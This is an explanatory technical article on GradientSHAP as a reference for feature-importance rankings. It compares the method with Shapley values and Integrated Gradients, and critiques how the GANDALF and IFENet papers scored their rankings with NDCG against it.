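# Using GradientSHAP as ground truth for feature-importance rankings

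## How GradientSHAP turns a model into a feature ranking

A machine-learning model computes an output from input values called features. A model for loan applications might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default. Deep neural networks do this with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters which features drive the output. Feature attribution methods score each feature by its contribution to the output. Sorting the features by score, from most to least important, gives a feature-importance ranking.

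GradientSHAP is a feature attribution method for neural networks and other models that have gradients. It measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, an input or set of inputs that represents "feature absent". It runs quickly, is available in common software packages, and has a name that links it to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Some researchers therefore treat its ranking as the correct one when they test a new ranking method. How much such a test can prove depends on what GradientSHAP computes, which its name describes poorly.

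### From one prediction to a ranking of the whole model

Most attribution methods start with a single prediction. For one loan applicant, the attributions might be +0.25 for debt, −0.10 for income and +0.02 for age, where a positive number means the feature raised the predicted risk. In GradientSHAP and related methods, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output at the baseline, which here is 0.17.

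A ranking for the model as a whole needs one score per feature across many examples. The usual recipe is to drop the signs and average. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define the global importance of feature i over m examples as

φ̄ᵢ = (1/m) · (|φᵢ(1)| + |φᵢ(2)| + … + |φᵢ(m)|)

where φᵢ(k) is the attribution of feature i in example k. If the signs stayed in, a feature that raises the output by 0.3 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half would score zero. The recipe has a blind spot of its own, though. A feature that contributes 0.1 to every prediction ties with one that contributes 1.0 to every tenth prediction and nothing to the rest.

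Feature importance has no single agreed definition. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) observe in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* that attribution methods typically differ in how they define importance, not only in how well they estimate it. Two methods can therefore both run without error and still rank the features differently.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be faithful or plausible, and the two are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person would expect.

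One common test of attributions for image classifiers uses photographs in which people have drawn a box around the object, and measures how much of the attribution falls inside the box. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which the paper's method also marked pixels on the leaf. If the network does use the leaf as a clue, a faithful attribution has to mark it, which lowers the attribution's score on the box test.

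Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a test of this kind on 11 vision models and five attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, using masks that mark an animal or a diseased area. Some models predicted well but had localisation precision close to zero. These models may have relied on something outside the mask, or the attribution method may have gone wrong, and the score can't be used to tell which.

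Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and artefacts of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. GradientSHAP gets most of its theoretical support from two older methods that are justified by axioms, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients.

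### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 for games in which a team of players earns a joint payoff and has to divide it. Let N be the set of n players and v(S) the payoff that a subset S of them would earn alone. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i. The bracket is the player's marginal contribution: what the payoff gains when i joins S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the players arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is a player's marginal contribution, averaged over all orders in which the players can arrive. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once: the shares add up to the whole payoff, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, interchangeable players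 get equal shares, and the shares from two games add when the games do.

In a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so one has to decide what to give the model when a feature is "absent". The simplest method keeps the input x's values for the features in S and takes the rest from a baseline x′. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the result Baseline Shapley, or Random Baseline Shapley when it is averaged over baselines drawn from a distribution. SHAP, the family of methods introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), instead defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. These choices can change the attributions a good deal.

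All the versions become impractical to calculate exactly when there are many features, because the number of subsets doubles with each one added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the limit for exact calculation at roughly 20 features, while an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000.

### Integrated Gradients

Gradients take much less computation. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes, and neural network software can compute it for all features in a single backward pass. On its own, the gradient is a bad measure of contribution because it describes the model only at one point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature would get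 no credit, although it accounts for the entire rise from the baseline at 0.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that between 20 and 300 gradient calls are enough.

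Sundararajan and Najmi use a cube to explain how Integrated Gradients relates to the Shapley value. The cube has one dimension per feature, with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. The Shapley value averages over all paths from baseline to input along the edges, where each step switches one feature all the way from its baseline value to its input value. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, changing all features together. If every feature is split into many tiny sub-features and Shapley values are computed for those, most of the paths stay close to the diagonal, and for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients. This limit, which economists call the Aumann-Shapley value, is a Shapley value for a game with infinitely many tiny players, which is a different game from the one with one player per feature.

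Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, notes that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the axioms uniquely determine Integrated Gradients, the method that uses the diagonal path. The paper supplies four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Even a sound uniqueness theorem proves only that exactly one method has the listed properties, and Baseline Shapley has its own uniqueness theorem with a slightly different list.

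### The algorithm

Integrated Gradients needs one baseline, and the choice is often arbitrary. For images, people commonly use a black picture. Since the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel then always gets zero, even in a picture where the black part matters. Erion and colleagues avoid a single choice by averaging over baselines taken from the training data. They named the method expected gradients:

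φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

with x′ drawn from the data and α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. GradientSHAP is the same method under another name, as the documentation page innsight's *Expected Gradients*, from a package for the R language, states outright. Papers and software often cite Lundberg and Lee for GradientSHAP, but their paper presents other estimators, such as Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, and does not contain this one.

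For one input x, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from the set of baselines.
2. Optionally, add a little Gaussian noise to x.
3. Draw a random α between 0 and 1 and go to the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the line.
4. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every feature at that point.
5. Multiply each feature's gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Repeat, and average the products for each feature.

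A user who wants a ranking of the whole model repeats this for many inputs and averages the absolute values.

The version in Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, follows these steps with five samples per input and no noise by default. According to its source code, Captum draws one α per sample and applies it to all features, so the point lies on the line, and it includes any noise in both the point and the difference in step 5. Users can switch off the multiplication, which leaves a plain average of gradients. That would change many rankings, because a raw gradient depends on units. For example, the gradient for income is a thousand times larger when income is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The Python package SHAP implements the method as GradientExplainer, with 200 samples by default.

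Baselines matter more than these settings. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ differs from the input, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. GradientSHAP with an even mix of these two baselines would converge to 1/4 for x₁ and 3/4 for x₂. The model and the prediction are the same in all three cases. Some users supply only one baseline. In *Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence*, Amico, Matteucci and Cafiero (2025) used only the mean flow of a turbulent jet, so the method they call Gradient-SHAP is Integrated Gradients with random sampling points.

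### What the method assumes

Captum's *attribution algorithms* overview page says that the output approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the inputs and the baselines. Lundberg and Lee introduced both conditions as optional shortcuts. Their SHAP value requires the model's expected output given the known features. If the features are independent, one can fill in the unknown ones from the whole dataset, ignoring the values of the known ones. If the model is also linear, one can fill in the unknown features' mean values instead of averaging the model's output over many samples.

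The two assumptions serve different purposes in GradientSHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Random Baseline Shapley equals the SHAP value defined by conditional expectations when baselines come from a distribution with independent features. Real features are seldom independent. For example, income and debt move together, and so do neighbouring pixels.

GradientSHAP relies on an assumption of linearity to connect its gradient average to the Shapley value. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the gradient is wᵢ everywhere, so GradientSHAP returns wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average baseline. With baselines drawn from the data, this is the formula that Lundberg and Lee derive for linear models with independent features. Ancona, Oztireli and Gross (2019) show in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* that, with a zero baseline, four different methods,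 including Integrated Gradients and the simple product of gradient and input, all produce exact Shapley values for a linear model. Agreement on linear models is therefore easy to get. But people use neural networks to capture nonlinear relations, for which this assumption is only a rough approximation, and the program does not report the resulting error.

### More samples do not lead to the Shapley value

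As the number of samples grows, GradientSHAP converges to the mean of Integrated Gradients over the baselines, which in general is not the Shapley value. Averaging over α with one baseline held fixed gives Integrated Gradients for that baseline, and averaging over baselines as well gives the mean. More samples therefore reduce the sampling noise but do not, in general, remove the difference from the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey miss this difference when they describe GradientSHAP, roughly, as a sampling-based estimator of the expected Shapley value. The SHAP documentation does distinguish the two, describing the values of Integrated Gradients as "a bit different from SHAP values".

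A small function shows that the difference can decide a ranking. Take

f = x₁·x₂² + 0.2·x₁

at the input (1, 1), with the single baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1.2.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. If x₁ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.2, and x₂ then adds 1.0. If x₂ is added first, it contributes nothing because x₁ is still zero, and x₁ then adds 1.2. The Shapley values are therefore 0.7 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

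On the diagonal both features equal α. The gradient for x₁ is x₂² + 0.2 = α² + 0.2, which integrates to 1/3 + 0.2, or about 0.53. The gradient for x₂ is 2·x₁·x₂ = 2α², which integrates to 2/3, or about 0.67, so x₂ is now the top feature. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives general formulas for this type of function, and these formulas give the same four numbers.

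The two methods differ on the term x₁·x₂². Neither feature contributes to it without the other, so the Shapley value splits it evenly. The diagonal method splits it one to two, in line with the exponents, because the output responds twice as strongly to x₂ at every point along the path. Both splits are defensible, and both add up to 1.2. Captum has an error check that compares the sum of the attributions with the change in output. It can catch a sample that is too small, but it can't reveal a difference between the two methods because both pass it.

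GradientSHAP puts x₂ first whenever the average of α² over the samples exceeds 0.2. With five samples, Captum's default, the average falls below 0.2 with probability π²/60, so about 16 percent of runs would return the Shapley order by chance. With 200 samples this practically never happens, so in this example more sampling makes the disagreement with the Shapley ranking more certain.

Other functions behave less dramatically. All the rows below use a baseline of zero.

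| Function | Input | Shapley value (x₁, x₂) | Integrated Gradients (x₁, x₂) | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | none |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 170, 46 | 180, 36 | none |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | a tie becomes a clear winner |
| x₁·x₂² + 0.2·x₁ | (1, 1) | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.53, 0.67 | reversed |

Sundararajan and colleagues give the minimum example and comment that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. A study sometimes cited as evidence for SHAP uses the maximum instead. Lundberg and Lee told participants about three men who earned money according to the best score among them. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and the participants had to divide the 5 dollars. Their answers agreed much better with Shapley values (3, 2 and 0) than with those of competing methods. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline would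 give all 5 dollars to the first man, so whatever support the study gives Shapley values does not extend to GradientSHAP. In any case, the study measured plausibility.

### When the two coincide

For some classes of function, the path makes no difference. The simplest is the additive model, f = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, which sums a separate curve for each feature. The gradient for one feature then does not depend on the others, so the edges and the diagonal give the same total. Feng and colleagues prove this for differentiable curves of any shape. They also prove it for products such as x₁·x₂·x₃, and hence for sums of such products. These functions are multilinear, meaning that the output is a straight-line function of each feature when the others are held fixed. The function x₁·x₂² is not multilinear because x₂ is squared.

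Hama and colleagues rescale the problem so that the baseline is 0 and the input is 1 for every feature. They then show that the methods also agree on products in which every feature passes through the same curve, such as exp(x₁)·exp(x₂), and on sums of such products. In the proof, both methods give the features equal shares by symmetry, and the shares must have the same sum under both methods, so they match. They concede that interactions of this kind are "still quite special", because swapping the features leaves them unchanged.

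All of these results carry over to GradientSHAP with many baselines, because if two attributions are equal for every baseline, their averages are equal too. The results don't show how much the methods differ on an actual network, which Feng and colleagues studied by simulation. They generated 10,000 noisy data points from a known function, fitted a neural network, and compared the two attributions at 100 random inputs. For an additive function, the two attributions are identical, and on the fitted network they differed only modestly. For a function with several interactions, including a maximum and a squared term, the differences were larger, but fitting the network did not increase them much. Feng and colleagues judge the differences "not excessively big" and recommend using whichever method is more convenient.

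That is reassuring for anyone who wants approximate values, but less so for rankings, because the simulations measured the size of the gaps and did not count reversals. A small gap can swap two features with close scores, while a large gap does not matter for a feature that is far ahead. Averaging over examples can also hide reversals. In the function x₁·x₂² + 0.2·x₁ with positive inputs and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients puts x₂ first, reversing the Shapley order, only when x₂ exceeds about 0.77. If both features are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the average scores for x₁ and x₂ are 0.18 and 0.08 by the Shapley value and 0.16 and 0.11 by Integrated Gradients, so the global order is the same. In a data set with mostly high values of x₂, Integrated Gradients would reverse the global order too.

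### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

Researchers usually use a rank correlation to compare a ranking with a reference ranking, which they treat as correct. The two common measures both range from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders.

Kendall's τ counts pairs. For every pair of features, check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite order and n features without ties,

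τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's ρ uses the distance each feature moves. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, then, again without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

For example, adding a third feature to the earlier function gives f = x₁·x₂² + 0.2·x₁ + 0.1·x₃, which we evaluate at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The new term is additive, so both methods give x₃ exactly 0.1. The Shapley order is x₁, x₂, x₃ and the GradientSHAP order, with enough samples, is x₂, x₁, x₃. The orders agree on two of the three pairs, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Two features differ by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 6·2/24 = 0.5. Some studies instead report the overlap among the top features, which here is zero for the top one and complete for the top two.

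Raising the weight on x₃ from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the Shapley order to x₁, x₃, x₂, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The GradientSHAP order becomes x₂, x₃, x₁, with scores of 0.67, 0.6 and 0.53. Both correlations drop to −1, although no feature's score differs by more than 0.17 between the methods. Rank correlations don't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so features with nearly equal scores can dominate the result.

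Correlations well below 1 are common between attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. How to interpret a correlation also depends on the number of features. Three features have only six possible orders, and three of these have a τ of at least 0.33 with any given reference, so a random ranking would reach that value half the time.

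## Scoring GANDALF and IFENet against GradientSHAP

Researchers often judge a new attribution method by how closely it agrees with an older one. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) keeps a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, and its entry on this practice lists 19 works from 2017 to 2024. Five of them compare feature attributions with SHAP estimates. Seven others measure the similarity among several methods and take high agreement as a sign that the methods converge on a reliable explanation. The entry also includes a 2020 objection by Kumar and colleagues that two methods can share biases or assumptions, which would make their agreement weak evidence that either is correct.

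The list is far from complete. For example, it omits two studies of neural networks for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as a bank's customer records). Both used GradientSHAP as the reference ranking, and the second cited the first as precedent.

### GANDALF's masks and two tests of them

Joseph and Raj (2022), in *GANDALF*, introduce a neural network that processes a table's features in a series of stages. Each stage has a mask, which holds one number per feature. The numbers in a mask are zero or positive and sum to 1, and the network learns them in training along with its other weights. Adding up the masks of all N stages gives an importance score for feature j:

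Iⱼ = M₁ⱼ + M₂ⱼ + … + M_Nⱼ

These scores come with the trained network, so a user gets a ranking without running a separate attribution method. Joseph and Raj acknowledged that no ground truth exists for judging this ranking, so they used two attribution methods, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, as a substitute. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity on a baseline input, then passes the differences back through the network to the features. Both methods explain a network's output by its change from a baseline, so they are not independent checks.

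Joseph and Raj used the top 25 features according to each method as a reference. Against each reference, they scored GANDALF's masks and the feature importances of XGBoost, a popular program that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. To keep the analysis simple, they used only the ten datasets without categorical features from the 18 in their main benchmark. They scored the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines and recommendations that gives higher scores to rankings with relevant items near the top. GANDALF's masks scored consistently higher than XGBoost's importances against both references.

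Joseph and Raj concluded from this only that GANDALF's feature importance is "at least as good" as the popular alternative for decision trees. They also ran a second test, which needs no other attribution method. They replaced the features with random Gaussian noise, first from most to least important according to the masks and then in reverse, and tracked how well the network still predicted. Performance dropped sharply when they began with the most important features and more slowly when they began with the least important. The drops were comparable to those for XGBoost's importances.

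The noise test is better evidence for the masks than the NDCG scores because it measures how predictions change when the network loses a feature. It supports the claim that features near the top of the ranking matter more than those near the bottom, though it is weaker evidence for the order within the top group. Its weakness is that noise can create rows unlike any in the training data. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) describes this shift as a major concern for tests that alter inputs without retraining the model. Joseph and Raj had a reason not to retrain, since a retrained model may use the remaining features differently, and the test would then no longer measure the original model.

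### IFENet and "true importance"

*Iterative Feature Exclusion Ranking for Deep Tabular Learning* (Shaninah, Baraka and Mohd Noor, 2024) proposes IFENet, a network with a module that scores the features before they reach a classifier. For a table with d features, the module makes d copies of each row and sets a different feature to zero in each copy. Each copy goes to its own attention unit, a single layer of weights followed by a softmax. The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1.

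The unit first computes a probability for each class, for instance "customer leaves" and "customer stays". It then multiplies each feature's weights by a constant and applies an exponential function, which widens the gaps between large and small weights. The feature's score is the average of the resulting values over the classes, weighted by the class probabilities. The module averages the scores from all d units, and a final softmax turns the averages into the importance scores S₁ to S_d.

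The module derives the scores from learned weights, and in a trained network the row affects them only through the class probabilities. Despite the word "exclusion" in its name, the module never measures how much the prediction changes when a feature is missing. A large Sⱼ therefore doesn't prove that feature j has a large influence, and that claim needs outside evidence.

Shaninah and colleagues checked their module's feature rankings against GradientSHAP alone, citing GANDALF for the choice. They used four public datasets, on telephone customers, home-equity credit, Titanic passengers and school students, and concluded that the module ranks features by their "true importance". This is a much stronger claim than Joseph and Raj made for GANDALF. They had used GradientSHAP as a stopgap because they had no ground truth.

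"True importance" could also mean either a feature's importance to a particular trained network or its importance in the world, as when a long contract affects whether a customer leaves. GradientSHAP concerns only importance to the network. If the network's output depends little on a useful feature, a faithful attribution will give that feature a low score.

Three of the paper's four experiments measure classification performance, which provides little evidence that the scores rank features in the right order. Multiplying each feature by a score that varies from row to row makes the network more flexible, and this could improve its predictions even if the scores describe importance poorly.

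### The model behind the reference

GradientSHAP requires a model with useful gradients, which XGBoost lacks. Each tree sorts rows into groups by thresholds, such as income above or below $40,000, and returns a fixed number for each group. The prediction is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and GradientSHAP would give every feature a score of zero.

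Joseph and Raj's reference must therefore describe a neural network, presumably GANDALF itself, although the paper does not specify which one. If so, the comparison measured both GANDALF's masks and XGBoost's importances against an explanation of GANDALF.

XGBoost's importances could be perfectly faithful to XGBoost and still score poorly against a neural network's GradientSHAP ranking. Suppose a table contains both monthly and annual income, which carry the same information. A neural network might use both equally, while XGBoost's trees might make nearly all their splits on annual income, and the two models could still predict equally well. The network's reference ranking would place the two features together, so the trees' correct ranking would lose points for placing monthly income near the bottom.

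Trees sometimes concentrate on a few features in this way. *Iterative Feature eXclusion (IFX)* (2024), whose method differs from IFENet's despite the similar name, forces XGBoost to learn from weaker features and reports better predictions in most cases. In Joseph and Raj's benchmark, GANDALF and XGBoost clearly learned different things on some datasets. On Bioresponse, for example, which has 419 features, GANDALF classified 88 percent of test cases correctly and XGBoost 79 percent.

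XGBoost's importance scores and GradientSHAP's also measure different things. XGBoost offers several kinds of importance, including one based on how much the splits on a feature reduce training error, and Joseph and Raj do not name the one they used. GradientSHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the model's output. The two kinds of score can rank features differently even for the same model. *Feature selection strategies* compares a SHAP ranking with one by built-in importance, apparently for the same tree-based model. The top three features are identical and 13 of the top 15 appear on both lists, but the feature ranked fourth by SHAP is eighth by built-in importance.

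A fairer comparison would score each ranking against a reference computed on its own model, which is feasible because the SHAP package includes an estimator for trees. Without such a reference, XGBoost's lower score could have come from a worse ranking, a different model or a different notion of importance. The NDCG results therefore can't support even the modest claim that GANDALF's importances are at least as good as XGBoost's. The noise test gives that claim some support, provided the test applied each ranking to its own model.

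The same question arises for IFENet, because Shaninah and colleagues do not report which model GradientSHAP explained. If it explained IFENet throughout, any rival model's ranking was at the same disadvantage as XGBoost's.

### A score inside its own reference

If the reference does describe IFENet, the comparison has a problem that comes from the design of the network. IFENet's classifier never receives the features as they are. It receives each feature multiplied by its importance score:

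zⱼ = Sⱼ · xⱼ

Write h for the classifier and f for the whole network, so that f(x) = h(z). GradientSHAP needs the gradient of f with respect to each feature. Changing xⱼ affects the output by two routes. It changes zⱼ directly, and it also changes the importance scores of all the features, since the module computes them from the row. By the product rule and the chain rule,

∂f/∂xⱼ = Sⱼ · hⱼ + Σₖ hₖ · xₖ · ∂Sₖ/∂xⱼ

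where hₖ is the rate at which the classifier's output changes with zₖ, and the sum runs over all features. GradientSHAP averages this gradient times xⱼ − x′ⱼ along the lines from the baselines to the input. If the importance scores change little along those lines, the sum nearly vanishes and Sⱼ comes out of the average:

φⱼ ≈ Sⱼ · average of (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · hⱼ

The GradientSHAP value for each feature is therefore the model's own importance score multiplied by another factor. The two rankings will match whenever that other factor is about the same size for every feature. This is somewhat more likely with IFENet because it applies batch normalisation to its input, which puts the features on a common scale and so makes their differences from the baseline more similar in size.

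The shared factor creates some agreement by itself, and the amount depends on how unequal the trained scores are. If the remaining factor varies across features independently of Sⱼ, and the logarithms of both are normally distributed with the same spread, Kendall's τ between the scores and the reference would average 0.5. A ranking unrelated to the network would average 0. If the scores are nearly uniform, so that their logarithms have only a fifth of the other factor's spread, the average τ would fall to about 0.13.

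This is not enough to dismiss the agreement as an artefact, because the multiplication by Sⱼ is part of what the network computes. A feature with a score close to zero hardly reaches the classifier and can influence the output only by changing the scores. If Sⱼ and GradientSHAP agree because Sⱼ controls how strongly the feature affects the prediction, then both describe the network correctly.

Agreement isn't guaranteed either, because the classifier can change the order of the features. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have fixed scores of 0.6 and 0.4 and are multiplied by those scores to give z₁ and z₂. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). If the classifier computes z₁ + z₂, GradientSHAP returns 0.6 and 0.4, which matches the order of the scores. If it computes z₁ + 3·z₂, GradientSHAP returns 0.6 and 1.2, and the order is reversed because x₂ now has twice the influence of x₁.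 A comparison with GradientSHAP is therefore a useful check on whether the classifier preserves the order given by the scores.

Agreement with GradientSHAP can't establish that IFENet's module has learned which features matter for the task. Suppose someone picked IFENet's scores at random, froze them, and followed them with a classifier that treats all its inputs alike. The scores would agree very well with GradientSHAP and describe that network accurately, but they would contain no information about which customers leave or which students pass. The comparison also can't fairly rank IFENet's scores above those of a method that doesn't change the network's input, because only IFENet's scores help determine the GradientSHAP values they are compared with.

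GANDALF's masks have a much looser connection to the gradient. Each stage of GANDALF combines the result of the previous stage, Hₙ₋₁, with a newly computed candidate, Cₙ:

Hₙ = (1 − gₙ) · Hₙ₋₁ + gₙ · Cₙ

The gate gₙ is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the candidate to let in. A second gate controls how much of the previous result goes into the candidate. The mask multiplies the features before they reach the two gates, but the candidate also receives the features unmasked. Joseph and Raj chose this design because they feared that masks with many zeros would hinder training, and they report that it worked better than masking everything.

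The mask value multiplies the terms in feature j's gradient that pass through the gates, but not the term that goes straight through the candidate. A feature can therefore dominate the prediction even if its mask value is zero in every stage. Conversely, if a trained network's gates gave no weight to any feature, the masks would not affect the output and could rank the features in any order.

Summing the masks adds another source of error because the sum counts every stage equally, even though a stage whose gate stays near zero barely changes the output. GANDALF also starts each mask from different random values to encourage variety, so a stage with little effect may keep much of its random starting order. The tuned networks had between 2 and 30 stages.

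For these reasons, GANDALF's masks are less likely to agree with GradientSHAP, and agreement is more informative when it occurs. It would be evidence that the network uses its unmasked features in roughly the order the masks suggest, which the design does not ensure.

### Why high NDCG scores can mean little

NDCG gives credit for each item in a ranking according to its relevance and its position. Let relᵢ be the relevance of the feature in place i, for instance its GradientSHAP score. The discounted cumulative gain of the first K places is

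DCG@K = rel₁/log₂(2) + rel₂/log₂(3) + … + rel_K/log₂(K + 1)

DCG@K gives full weight to the feature ranked first, 63 percent to the second and 50 percent to the third. Dividing it by the DCG@K of the reference ranking gives NDCG@K, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

Shaninah and colleagues describe an NDCG of 0 as the worst ranking, but NDCG can be 0 only if every feature in the first K places has a relevance of zero. When all the features have positive scores, even the worst possible order has an NDCG well above 0. For example, if three features have reference scores of 5, 4 and 3, the perfect order has a DCG of 5 + 4 · 0.631 + 3 · 0.5 = 9.02. The reversed order has a DCG of 3 + 4 · 0.631 + 5 · 0.5 = 8.02, so its NDCG is 0.89. The table gives all six orders, with Kendall's τ for comparison.

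| Order of the reference scores | NDCG | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5, 3, 4 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 5 | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.89 | −1.00 |

A random ranking averages 0.94 here. The lowest possible score drops with more features but stays high. IFENet's Titanic dataset has 14 features. If their reference scores ran evenly from 14 down to 1, a fully reversed ranking would score 0.66 and a random one would average 0.83.

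The lowest possible NDCG also depends on how unequal the reference scores are. With scores of 100, 10 and 1, the reversed ranking of three features gets 0.54 and a random one averages 0.74. An NDCG of 0.9 can therefore be worse than chance on one dataset and well above it on another. The same can happen with two models on the same dataset if each has its own reference.

Some versions of NDCG replace the relevance with 2^rel − 1, which gives the highest scores more weight. For reference scores of 5, 4 and 3, this lowers the reversed ranking's NDCG to 0.73 and the average for random rankings to 0.86. This change makes little difference when the attributions are small fractions, as they often are for a predicted probability, because 2^rel − 1 is then nearly proportional to the relevance.

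The choice of 25 features creates another problem for GANDALF's test. Joseph and Raj treated the top 25 as the ground truth but did not specify whether these features had graded scores or simply counted as relevant, with all others irrelevant. In the second case, a dataset with 25 features or fewer has no irrelevant ones, so every ranking gets an NDCG of exactly 1 at every K.

Three of the ten datasets are that small. For the rest, each place in a random ranking holds a relevant feature with probability 25/n, where n is the number of features. For K up to 25, the random ranking's expected NDCG is also 25/n.

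| Dataset | Features | Expected NDCG of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| cpu_act | 21 | 1.00 |
| heloc | 22 | 1.00 |
| Higgs | 24 | 1.00 |
| pol | 26 | 0.96 |
| Ailerons | 33 | 0.76 |
| yprop_4_1 | 42 | 0.60 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 0.50 |
| jannis | 54 | 0.46 |
| superconduct | 79 | 0.32 |
| Bioresponse | 419 | 0.06 |

A random ranking would average 0.67 over the ten datasets. GANDALF's advantage over XGBoost would then have to come entirely from the seven larger datasets. On pol, where only one of the 26 features is irrelevant, even the worst ranking has an NDCG@25 of 0.88. The test is also lenient at K = 1, because a ranking passes if its top feature is anywhere in the reference's top 25.

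If the relevance was graded, scores on the small datasets do distinguish good rankings from bad ones, but the lowest possible score is high, as in the earlier examples. This doesn't change which of two rankings scores higher against the same reference, but it makes the gap between them look small and both rankings look good.

An easy fix is to score a thousand random rankings against the same reference and report their average, or to rescale scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. On that scale, the score for the order 4, 5, 3 in the example falls from 0.96 to 0.26.

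### Settings that neither paper reports

Neither paper gives the baselines, the number of samples or the rule for combining the attributions of many rows into a single ranking, so a reader could not recompute either reference from the text. Both teams have published code, which may contain some of this information, but a reader of the papers alone cannot judge how far the results depend on these choices.

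The choice of baseline can change the feature ranking even for a very simple model. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is spread evenly between 99 and 101 and x₂ between −10 and 10. With a baseline of zero, the mean absolute attributions are 100 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. With baselines drawn from the data, they are 0.5 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. The attributions measure how the output differs from that of a row of zeros in the first case, and from that of a typical row in the second. This matters for IFENet because Shaninah and colleagues did not normalise the numerical features before giving them to the network, so a zero in the raw table may be far from a typical value.

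Real networks can be just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. According to *RankSHAP* (2024), Fernando and colleagues used the related method DeepSHAP in 2019 to explain models that rank search results, and found little correlation between the attributions from different baselines, even for the same query.

IFENet's datasets include categorical features, which complicate the use of GradientSHAP. Joseph and Raj avoided this problem by leaving such features out. Shaninah and colleagues one-hot encoded them, giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. A customer with a monthly contract has a 1 in the "monthly" column and a 0 in the "two-year" column. GradientSHAP evaluates the network at points on the line between this customer and a baseline customer with a two-year contract, such as 0.7 monthly and 0.3 two-year. No real customer has such a contract, so the network was never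 trained on one. Ranking the original features also requires combining each feature's columns into one score. Adding the columns' signed attributions lets them cancel, while adding their absolute values favours features with many categories.

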